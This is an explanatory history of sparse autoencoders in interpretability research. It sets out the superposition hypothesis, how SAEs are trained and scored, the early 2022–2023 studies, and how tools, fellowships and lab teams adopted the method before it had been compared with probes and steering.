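# Sparse autoencoders in interpretability research, 2023–2025: a field-wide commitment before validation

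## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it was meant to solve

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to split that activity into parts that people can interpret. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the internals of trained networks to find out how they compute their outputs. Between late 2023 and early 2025, much of the field (company laboratories, fellowship projects, developers of open tools) adopted SAEs to study language models before anyone had shown that they beat simpler methods on practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported weak results for SAEs in such a comparison and gave them a lower priority.

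### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for every token. These vectors are the model's activations, and later layers get all their information about the text from them.

The obvious unit to read is the single neuron, which is one entry of the vector at certain layers. Some neurons track one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. An analyst learns very little when such a neuron fires. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

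The explanation that most of the field adopted is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) sets out in detail. A feature here is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "written in French". Under the hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, an activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, and there are more features than neurons. Because a space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, some of the feature directions must overlap, and a reading taken along one also picks up part of the others, which is called interference. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most tokens, because two overlapping features then rarely occur together. The number of almost perpendicular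 directions also grows exponentially with n, so there is room for many features that overlap only slightly.

Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen. They trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. One network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A purely linear network never stored more features than it had dimensions. The paper called it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real language models.

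Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so polysemanticity alone doesn't show that a network uses it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that if a network stores its features at right angles to each other, but in directions that don't line up with individual neurons, every neuron will still look polysemantic. They therefore define superposition as feature directions overlapping while some decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

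Bricken and colleagues found a second cause of polysemanticity when they tried to build models without superposition. They trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and splits its prediction evenly among the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for either of the first two features, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training to predict the next token therefore favors the neuron that fires for two features.

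After ruling out that approach, the team looked for the directions in an ordinary model that had already been trained. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning. Given many vectors, the task is to find a set of directions (the dictionary) such that each vector is a sum of only a few of them. The SAE is one of the simpler methods for doing this. Bricken and colleagues first tried several classical algorithms. They preferred the SAE because it could handle billions of activations and because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model's own layers cannot access.

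### How the method works

The researcher first picks one place in the model, runs a large body of text through it and saves the activations found there. The SAE then processes each saved vector x in two steps. The encoder multiplies the vector by a matrix E, with an offset before and after, and replaces every negative result with zero (the operation called ReLU):

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

Each entry of f is a latent. There are usually many more latents than entries in x; in the largest dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, 256 times more. The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from the latents:

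x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here each d is a direction of length one that belongs to one latent. Training adjusts the encoder, the offsets and the directions together, to make the following loss small over the whole collection:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the SAE fails to rebuild. The second, called the sparsity penalty or L1 penalty, is the total latent activation multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, a network with so many latents could copy its input without separating it into parts. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high λ leaves few latents active and loses information, while a low λ rebuilds the vector well but uses many latents that are harder to interpret. The directions need a fixed length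 because training could otherwise make them ten times longer and the latents ten times smaller, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and cut the penalty to a tenth.

No term in this loss measures whether a latent is meaningful. Researchers expected the latents to be interpretable because they believed the model's own features are sparse, so a sparse description would tend to recover them. Many papers use "feature" both for the latent and for the thing in the model it may or may not match. Here, "feature" always means the thing in the model.

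### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows how sparsity makes the separation possible. Place three features in a plane at 120 degrees to each other: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If the first feature is present with strength 3 and the others are absent, the activation is (3, 0). Projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 3, −1.5 and −1.5. The ReLU sets the two negative values, which are pure interference, to zero, leaving the correct strengths of 3, 0 and 0.

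Now suppose the first feature has strength 3 and the second has strength 2, so the activation is (2, 1.73). Many combinations of the three directions produce this point, because the directions sum to zero and adding an equal amount of each changes nothing. Strengths of (3, 2, 0), (4, 3, 1) and (5, 4, 2) all fit, with sums of 5, 8 and 11. The penalty in the loss favors the smallest sum, which here selects (3, 2, 0), the true answer.

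The encoder is less accurate than the rule. Readings along the three directions are now 2, 0.5 and −2.5, so it outputs strengths of 2 and 0.5 when the true strengths are 3 and 2. No other encoder weights would get every pair right in this arrangement. More generally, according to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost as fast as the square of the number of active features, while a full search for the sparsest answer can work with a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number.

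The features must also actually be sparse. If all three are present, at strengths 3, 2 and 1, the activation is the same as it would be at strengths 2, 1 and 0, so the third feature can't be recovered from this activation alone.

### Why the penalty shrinks the numbers

The penalty has a side effect that shows up even when a perfect reconstruction is available. Consider a single latent whose direction is correct and has length one, and let a be the true strength of the feature. If the latent reports f, the squared error is (a − f)² and the penalty is λf, so training minimises

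(a − f)² + λf

The slope of this expression with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ. Setting it to zero gives f = a − λ/2. With λ = 1, a true strength of 3 comes out as 2.5, a true strength of 1 comes out as 0.5, and anything below 0.5 comes out as zero. Switching off faint readings is the intended effect, but every strong reading also loses half a unit.

The statistician Robert Tibshirani described the effect for L1 penalties in 1996, according to *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, identified it in SAEs trained on language models. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested it directly in one trained SAE by re-fitting only the strengths of the active latents, keeping the choice of latents and the decoder fixed. The strengths rose by nearly a quarter on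 average, and 91% of that SAE's reconstruction gap closed.

Rescaling afterwards does not fully fix the problem. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue that the penalty can also distort the learned directions. They attribute this to the encoder doing two jobs. It needs the penalty to decide which latents are active, but it also estimates how strong they are, and there the penalty only adds bias. Several later designs separate the two jobs or replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents.

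### How researchers score an SAE

L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Researchers would like to penalise L0 directly, but a count changes in jumps and so provides no gradient for training. The loss therefore penalises the sum of the activations instead.

Reconstruction error measures the distance between x and x̂, but some of what the SAE misses may affect the model's predictions and some may not. Loss recovered is meant to measure the part that does. The researcher runs the language model three times: unaltered, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations, and with zeros in their place. If the model's prediction loss is 3.0 unaltered, 3.5 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with zeros, the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.5, compared with 5.0 for zeros, so the loss recovered is 90%. The percentage overstates the SAE's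 quality when zeros do great damage, because even a poor reconstruction then scores well. Perplexity (roughly, the effective number of candidates for the next token) is a more direct measure. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) replaced the activations at one layer of a small model, Pythia-70M, with reconstructions, and its perplexity rose from 25 to 40.

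To measure how readable latents are, the field borrowed a procedure that OpenAI researchers had published in 2023 for neurons. In this procedure, called auto-interpretation, a language model writes an explanation of a latent, which is then scored by how well it predicts when the latent fires. Cunningham and colleagues ran each latent on short fragments from 50,000 lines of web text and took the twenty fragments on which it fired most strongly. They showed five of these to GPT-4 and asked what the latent responds to. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on each token of ten other fragments, five on which it fired strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, the explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, one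 about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

Scores fell markedly when only random fragments were used, though the latents still did better than the alternatives, most clearly in the early layers. A more basic limit is that the procedure tests when a latent fires but not what the model does with it. Shi and colleagues point out that the network may not use a feature even if it is easy to describe in words.

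### Linear probes and steering

Sparse autoencoders are usually compared with two simpler methods. The first, a linear probe, is a classifier for one chosen property. The researcher collects activations from texts with and without the property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits a direction w and a threshold so that w·x is above the threshold when the property is present. A probe takes little compute but needs labelled examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team behind the March 2025 reassessment, call it a commonly used and effective baseline.

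In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of some direction to the model's activations while it runs and observes how the output changes, whereas a probe only reads activations. The direction can be the average activation on one kind of text minus the average on another, or it can come from an SAE's decoder. Bricken and colleagues took a latent that fires on Arabic script, held it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and used the changed output to confirm their interpretation of the latent.

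Probes and steering by subtraction require someone to name a concept first. An SAE learns thousands of directions from unlabelled text, and people then have to work out what they represent. This difference was the main argument for spending the extra resources that SAEs require.

### Two hopes, and no answer to check them against

The larger hope was to list every feature in a model. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive, and saw no way to show this by testing behaviour case by case. If researchers could "identify and enumerate over all features", they could look for the dangerous ones and make claims about everything the model might do, including dangers that nobody had thought to test for. The field calls this enumerative safety. Cunningham and colleagues described it as an "ambitious dream" and offered their own work as a step towards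 it. The goal is very demanding, because a list that covers 95% of a model's features guarantees nothing about the rest.

The smaller hope was for a rough exploratory tool that could point researchers to concepts or oddities in a model worth a closer look. An incomplete and somewhat distorted dictionary could do that. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) later defended the method on the basis of this use. Smith and colleagues make the same distinction between a canonical set of true concepts and an imperfect but useful tool, and they doubt whether such canonical concepts exist.

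Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so nobody can say what share of them a dictionary has found, or how many latents it should have. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a hint in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. A kink in the curve might have indicated a natural number of active latents, but the curve was smooth, which they took as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists. Exploratory work also has no reference list to check against, because it aims to find things nobody had listed beforehand. Researchers can test a discovery once they have made it, but they don't know what the tool missed, or what a tool that takes less compute would have found in the same time.

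Bricken and colleagues reported spending "quite some time" looking for one number that would show whether an SAE was working, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but they found none that satisfied them. They relied instead on reconstruction error, how often latents fired, toy models with known features, and reading the latents to see if they made sense. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, proposed a partial solution in which researchers choose a task whose relevant concepts they already know, build a dictionary for it from labelled data, and compare the SAE with that dictionary. This provides a reference point, but only for concepts that researchers can name in advance.

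## The first results and what they showed, late 2022 to October 2023

Dictionary learning on language data is older than the superposition hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues list several groups that had found interpretable structure in word embeddings (fixed vectors that represent words), including one that used a sparse autoencoder. In 2021 Yun and colleagues learned a dictionary for a 12-layer transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, but it had fewer directions than the activations had dimensions, which is too few to undo superposition. The work that began in late 2022 used dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, and by 2023 researchers were also checking whether the latents affected the model's output.

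The first attempt was *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report that Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture posted in December 2022. Sharkey later supervised the project of Cunningham and colleagues, which appeared in September 2023. Bricken and colleagues, working in parallel at Anthropic, published their work in October.

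The three studies took activations from two places in the transformer: MLP layers, which contain neurons in the usual sense, and the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. All three used text from the Pile, a large public collection.

| | Conjecture | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Artificial data, then a six-layer model with 31 million parameters | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | A one-layer model |
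| Activations | MLP layers | Mainly the residual stream, 512 or 1,024 numbers wide | The MLP layer, 512 neurons |
| Latents | 512 for most artificial data; many sizes for the model | Half to eight times the width of the stream | 512 to 131,072; mostly 4,096 |
| Training data for the SAE | Activations on Wikipedia text | 5 to 50 million activation vectors | 8 billion activation vectors |
| Rating | Match with known directions (artificial data only) | Auto-interpretation | Blind human rating and auto-interpretation |
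| Comparison | Dictionaries of other sizes | Single coordinates, random directions, two classical decompositions | Neurons |

### Recovering directions known in advance

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge started with data for which they knew the answer. They drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions and built each data point as a sum of about five of them. Then they trained an SAE on the result and measured how well its directions d matched the true directions t:

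match = average over all t of (the largest cosine similarity between t and any d)

A score of 1 means every true direction has an exact counterpart in the dictionary. A plain SAE scored close to 1, to the authors' "slight surprise". The penalty λ could vary over almost a factor of ten, and the dictionary could be up to eight times too large, without much harm.

The true directions in a real model are unknown, so the researchers looked for indirect signs that had accompanied good recovery on the artificial data. One sign was that dead latents, which never fire, appeared once the dictionary was larger than needed. Another was that the loss plateaued as the penalty rose. They also compared dictionaries of different sizes, reasoning that two that agree are probably both right because only one of the many possible dictionaries is correct.

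On the six-layer language model, these signs did not agree. No latents died even in the largest dictionaries, the loss showed no clear optimum, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions. Taken at face value, the absence of dead latents implied more than 100,000 features in a model whose residual stream has 256 dimensions. The researchers asked readers to take the dead-latent plot with "a very heavy pinch of salt". They suggested that the dictionaries might be too small or undertrained, that the data might be too noisy, or that real activations might contain no consistent set of true features. They said that if the number was right, the method might take more compute than training the model under study.

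In a later review of the post, Sharkey called the language-model results "underwhelming" and regretted giving the figure of 100,000, because many people had read too much into it. He estimated that the post had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months.

The follow-up, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* (April 2023), describes an even smaller model, with six layers and only 64 neurons per MLP layer. Its plots looked much more like those from the artificial data. The update estimates, "very, very tentatively", that one layer had 512 to 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label. One latent fired on the full stop after "Mr". In June, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) reproduced the part with artificial data and released code for it, because Conjecture's code was proprietary. So by the middle of 2023 the best evidence for the method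 came from data that researchers had built to satisfy its assumptions, and from one very small model.

### Latents against other directions

Cunningham and colleagues moved to public models and tested whether people, or at least GPT-4, could make sense of the latents. Each SAE took under an hour to train on a single graphics processor. Using the auto-interpretation scores described earlier, they compared the latents with single coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by two older methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, while ICA looks for directions along which the distribution of the data least resembles a bell curve.

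They scored 150 directions of each kind per layer. The latents scored far higher than everything else in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. ICA matched them in layer 4, and the SAE had almost no advantage in the last layer. They could not tell whether the SAE or the scoring procedure caused the decline. Late layers prepare the model's output, so a latent there may be easier to explain by its effect on what the model writes than by the text on which it fires, and the scoring procedure uses only the latter.

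The comparison may have been unfair, because a latent fires only above a threshold while a PCA direction counts as active on half of all inputs. Allowing only a few PCA or ICA directions to be active at a time closed no more than a small fraction of the gap. The latents' lead in early layers therefore looks real, though some of the baselines were weak, since single coordinates of the residual stream were no easier to interpret than random directions.

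A result in the paper's appendix matters more for the theory, because it shows that readable latents are not by themselves evidence that an SAE has separated features in superposition. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as large ones, though the larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions. The method had mixed success on MLP layers. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might fire often enough for anyone to rate them.

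The same paper also contains the period's nearest thing to a contest on a task. Pythia-410M can complete "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with the right name. The authors wanted to make the model behave as if the sentence had said Vanessa instead of Bob, with as few changes as possible. They ran the model on both sentences, recorded the strength of each latent in each run, and edited the activation x at every token:

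x′ = x + sum over the chosen latents of (strength with Vanessa − strength with Bob) × d

They then measured how far the edited model's predictions still were from those for the Vanessa sentence. Editing along SAE latents took fewer and smaller changes than editing along PCA directions. An SAE without the sparsity penalty did not show this advantage, so sparsity explained at least part of it. But with sparser dictionaries, the predictions stopped improving further from the target, because some of the information the model used was in the reconstruction error. PCA was the only outside method they compared, and they wrote that "more work is needed" before anyone could expect the result to hold on similar tasks.

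### The Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues gave the fullest case for a single latent. Latent 3,450 in their main dictionary fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script. To test that reading they needed a measure of "Arabic script" that did not depend on the SAE, and they used

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

which is positive when a string s is more likely in Arabic-script text than in text at large. It is easy to compute because Arabic characters occupy known ranges of character codes.

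Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, a share more than 600 times as large. Arabic's share of those tokens rises with activation strength, from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% above an activation of 5. The latent misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", but in the cases checked, another Arabic latent fired there instead. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activation and the script measure had a correlation of 0.74.

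This does not show whether the model uses the direction. An SAE learns from activations alone, so it could pick up a pattern in the text that makes no difference to the model's output. "Towards Monosemanticity" tested this by setting the latent to zero and running the rest of the model. The model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, while its predictions of some punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts got better. This result is the strongest part of the case because it is independent evidence: the SAE's training did not use the model's output.

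The Arabic latent also differs from any single neuron. The neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Towards Monosemanticity also compared the latent with those from a second model, which was trained from a different random starting point and given its own SAE. One of the second model's latents had a correlation of 0.91 with the first. Across the whole dictionary, the median latent had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. The two models shared their architecture and training text, however, and the paper called this "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for".

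They did the same for latents that fire on DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), and acknowledged that they had "cherry-picked" these to be easy to analyse. The test relies on a simple rule that already identifies the concept, as a rule about characters does for Arabic script, and a concept with such a rule can be found without an SAE. There is no such rule for text about fantasy games, which they gave as an example of a harder case.

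### The typical latent

For the rest of the dictionary, Bricken and colleagues relied on ratings. They first set aside the 460 of 4,096 latents that never fired or fired on less than one token in a million. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, then scored a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation, because many neurons seem to have one meaning if you look only at the text on which they fire most strongly. He gave each a score out of 14, based on criteria that included how consistent the examples were and whether the effect on the output made sense. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. The gap is very large, but it comes from one rater and 162 latents and neurons in total.

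The automated ratings also favored latents over neurons, but by a smaller margin in the one test with a clear chance level. Anthropic's model Claude received an explanation of a latent or neuron and judged which tokens that unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

To test whether an SAE would produce readable latents from any network that processes text, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled their model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the resulting latents fired on a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that the trained model contains structure beyond that of the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later complicated this conclusion by finding that SAE quality metrics are broadly similar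 for random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. Both findings can be true, since Bricken and colleagues read the latents themselves while the later study compared metrics. But good scores are then weaker evidence than they seemed in 2023 that a latent reflects something the model has learned.

Neel Nanda, then an outside commentator on the paper, trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and reported that the core results "seem to replicate", with a significant fraction of latents interpretable. He also found that more than half of the latents fired very rarely and that almost all of these had the same encoder direction. This direction appeared again when he retrained from different initializations, and he could not work out what it meant.

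### What nobody had tested

By October 2023, researchers had good evidence that SAE latents are easier to interpret than neurons in a one-layer model, and easier to interpret than several other kinds of direction in the early layers of a small public model. They also had evidence that some latents affect the output as their descriptions suggest.

Neither 2023 paper compared an SAE with a linear probe or with steering by subtraction. Bricken and colleagues said a good decomposition would allow, among other things, monitoring a network for a chosen feature and changing its behaviour predictably. Probes and steering vectors are the obvious alternatives for those tasks, at least when someone can name the concept. SAE features were more readable than neurons, but that does not show whether SAEs would do these tasks better than probes or steering vectors.

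Even for a one-layer model, the dictionaries were incomplete. The main dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. The paper advised taking such figures "with a significant grain of salt", since each further gain may require many more latents. It also suspected that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations". Larger dictionaries continued to reveal rarer latents and divide old ones into narrower ones (feature splitting), and even with 256 latents per neuron, the paper did not consider the model's features exhausted. Cunningham and colleagues also wrote of their own SAEs that "our dictionaries fail to capture all the information in a layer's activations".

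Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model, in which a latent acts almost linearly on the output. They acknowledged that this made their results less likely to generalise, and cited Cunningham and colleagues' work as reassurance. They also estimated how large an autoencoder a larger model might need. For a layer of 10,000 neurons with 100 latents per neuron, the encoder and decoder would each have 10 billion weights (10,000 × 1,000,000), or 20 billion in total for that layer.

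Anthropic's announcement kept to what the paper had shown, claiming better units of analysis "in small transformer models". *The Story So Far*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a less restrained mood, calling the result the field's "first big breakthrough" and saying that "spirits were high". Some of that optimism is in the paper too. Bricken and colleagues admitted to "wandering in the dark" in recognising good latents, yet they expected much of mechanistic interpretability to now depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", the kind that large AI companies are good at. That forecast assumes that the latents obtained by scaling would be worth having.

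## How fellowships, open tools and lab teams turned to one method, October 2023 to mid-2024

### Tools that removed the start-up cost

Neel Nanda posted his replication of Bricken and colleagues' work on 23 October 2023, less than three weeks after their paper appeared. He also released trained SAEs, his training code and a notebook that loads an SAE in a web browser and shows how to interpret a latent. He called the code "scrappy", but others used it. Each SAE in *gpt2 small sparse autoencoders*, a downloadable set for OpenAI's small public model from 2019, was trained with Nanda's code on a billion tokens.

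In November, Callum McDougall published SAE exercises he had written for ARENA, a programme that teaches engineering skills for AI safety research. He explains in *sae exercises mats* that he released them separately from the course after talking to Nanda and others involved with MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a fellowship that pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors.

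A newcomer who knew the method still needed an SAE to work on. In December, Marks (2023) released a set for the MLP layers of Pythia-70M, along with the training code, in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*. He and Aaron Mueller had wanted to work on an application of SAEs but had none to use. Marks judged the results "decent, but not amazing", though good enough for other people to start projects with.

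On 2 February 2024, Joseph Bloom published twelve SAEs, one for each layer of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents each (Bloom, 2024, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*). On average, 12 latents were active per token at the first layer and 71 at the tenth. Replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57.

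The SAEs were cheap to train. A week earlier, Bloom had trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on a billion tokens in 20 hours on one graphics processor, for about $10. The smaller ones he published took about three hours each on 300 million tokens, which at the same hourly rate is about $1.50 per SAE and less than $20 for the set. Newcomers could download them for free and load the model, the SAE and matching text with a few lines of code. Bloom also suggested starter projects, none of which compared an SAE with a probe. They included finding latents that fire together or that duplicate each other across layers, and finding cases where a latent's dashboard (a page showing the text on which it fires most strongly and its effect on the output) is misleading.

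Bloom had not planned to share his training code. The introduction to *MATS SAE Training* says he decided to turn it into a proper library after hearing that others found it useful. Judging from Bloom's repositories, that library appears to have become SAELens. The package lets researchers train SAEs, load ones that others have trained, and generate dashboards (Bloom and Chanin, 2024, *SAE Lens*). piwheels' *sae-lens* page lists the package's first release on 6 April 2024 and 38 more by the end of June. Its users therefore had an actively maintained tool, but one that changed every few days.

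Neuronpedia, a website built by the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, let people explore SAEs without writing code. It started as a game in which players explained neurons, but in early 2024, under Bloom's direction, it dropped the game and began to serve researchers. When the change was announced in March, the site hosted more than 600,000 dashboards and had a year's funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety work. Visitors could search the latents, type in their own text to see which fired, and read explanations written by GPT-3.5, which the founders admitted were "not currently amazing". The founders said that if SAEs turned out to be bad, the site would help researchers find out quickly, possibly by benchmarking SAEs against other techniques.

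GPT-2 Small became the common test model. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists SAEs from Bloom (February 2024), a team studying attention layers (March), the safety organisation Apollo Research (May) and OpenAI (June). Researchers could compare several SAEs for the same activations, but much of what newcomers learned about SAEs in these months came from one small model.

### Fellows and their mentors

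Bloom produced his SAEs in the winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS, with Nanda and Arthur Conmy as mentors. Another project from that cohort applied the method to attention layers, which move information between tokens. The work moved quickly, judging by the dates of posts indexed under *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish. A post on a two-layer model appeared on 16 January 2024, and one on GPT-2 Small followed on 3 February. A survey of every attention head in GPT-2 Small appeared in March, and a post on using attention SAEs to trace how a model computes an answer appeared in June.

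The February post, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, reports interpretable latents in every layer and reconstructions that often recover more than 80% of the loss. The fellows measured recovery against a baseline of zeroed activations, which can make a poor reconstruction look better than it is. They released these SAEs too, which gave other people a starting point.

Lee Sharkey, who had led Conjecture's first report, was working through MATS and Apollo Research. Ben Wright worked with him to study why the L1 penalty shrinks latents, and other collaborators tried versions of the method on attention. Dan Braun, another author of the Conjecture report, worked with Sharkey and others on end-to-end SAEs, which Apollo released in May 2024. An ordinary SAE learns to rebuild activations, including parts that the model may never use, whereas an end-to-end SAE learns to preserve the activations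 in later layers and the model's final predictions. The end-to-end version needed fewer latents to explain the same amount of the model's behaviour, which implied that ordinary SAEs used some of their capacity on directions that mattered little to the model.

Mentors clearly had influence, but it is harder to say how much of the method's growth they caused. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga attributes much of its popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of young people he mentored. This opinion came later, from someone who had not followed the excitement at its peak. Bloom, a former computational biologist, acknowledged his mentors but also gave his own reasons for choosing the topic. He called SAEs a "major scientific breakthrough", comparable to DNA sequencing. He thought some forms of AI misalignment might be tractable only with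 insight into a model's internals, just as sequencing had led to therapies that nobody would otherwise have found. He also warned that a model performing worse with reconstructed activations is like a sequencer whose output is too unreliable to put back into the bacteria.

### What the lab teams worked on

On 19 April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic science. Nanda and Conmy, Bloom's mentors at MATS, were both on the team.

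The update includes one of the period's few comparisons between SAEs and a simpler method. Nanda and Conmy took steering vectors from earlier work on GPT-2 XL and used an SAE to break them into latents. For anger, they found a single latent that steered better than the original vector. For weddings, the SAE's reconstruction of the vector steered slightly worse than the original. Tests of two concepts in one model were too limited to show which method was better, and the team presented the results as the kind a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

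Another experiment separated the quality of a dictionary from the quality of its encoder. The team threw away a trained SAE's encoder, kept the decoder's directions and searched for the best strengths of those directions for each activation. SAEs trained with many active latents had better dictionaries, even when the search allowed only a few latents to be active. An SAE with a low L0 may therefore have learned worse directions, even though it scores better on sparsity.

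Anthropic published similar informal updates most months. In January 2024 it described SAEs trained on an eight-layer model. They again produced interpretable latents, but Anthropic still had no clear evidence that these were the model's "true features" or that the dictionary contained all of them. By April, its 17-person interpretability group had teams for dictionary learning, attention and circuits.

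Much of the April update is about training. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe a new penalty that multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its direction:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_M‖d_M‖)

Lengthening a direction no longer lowers the penalty, so the directions don't need a fixed length. The team considered this its most important change since "Towards Monosemanticity". Along with other adjustments, it let the team train dictionaries of several million latents with less than 1% of them dead.

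In the same update, Jack Lindsey tested whether the directions that SAEs find affect a model's output. He set single latents to zero or doubled them in a four-layer model and compared the damage with that from other changes to the activations. His preliminary result was that latents influence the output significantly more than chance would predict. This is useful evidence, but directions found with a probe or a steering vector might also influence the output.

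The labs and the fellows reacted quickly to each other's work. Nanda had noticed that rarely firing latents shared almost the same encoder direction, and Anthropic took up the finding in February. Another shared problem was dead latents, which stay dead because they get no training signal. The usual remedy was resampling, which gives them new weights at intervals. In January, Anthropic proposed "ghost gradients", an extra term in the loss that pulls dead latents towards whatever the SAE is failing to rebuild. Bloom adopted it at once and credited it with much of the reduction in his training time. Right after he published, a reader found an error in his code, and Bloom concluded that he had fewer dead latents largely because his dictionaries were smaller. DeepMind then found that the original version of ghost gradients did worse than resampling and that a modified version was about as good.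 By April, Anthropic used neither ghost gradients nor resampling. The researchers corrected each other within weeks on how to train SAEs, but these exchanges did not address whether to use them.

### Sharkey's case for the method

Sharkey published the fullest written case for betting on sparse autoencoders on 3 April 2024, in a research agenda called "Sparsify". He planned to follow it for at least two years and hoped others would join him.

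He started from a trade-off between the accuracy of a description and its length. A network's weights describe it perfectly, but the description is far too long for a person to learn anything from it. He therefore wanted a small number of parts that together behaved like the original network and that people could describe briefly and correctly. In his view, each earlier approach failed at least one of these requirements. For example, maps of which inputs influenced an output were often misleading, and neurons needed long descriptions because they were polysemantic.

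SAEs appealed to Sharkey because their training loss directly targets two of these aims, accuracy and the use of few parts on any one input. The third aim was parts with short descriptions in words. Sharkey admitted that he had no formal reason to expect sparse latents to be easy to describe, only the observation that this "appears to work" and a vague assumption that the data contain sparse features. He said he would support research that examined this assumption but did not intend to do it himself.

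Sharkey also argued for changing how the field chose its questions. Earlier studies had picked a task, such as working out which name completes a sentence, and then looked for the parts of the model that perform it. But a network may not divide its work into the tasks people would choose. He preferred to collect large amounts of data, let an unsupervised method find the structure, and form hypotheses afterwards, as in genomics. This argument favors SAEs, which are unsupervised, over probes.

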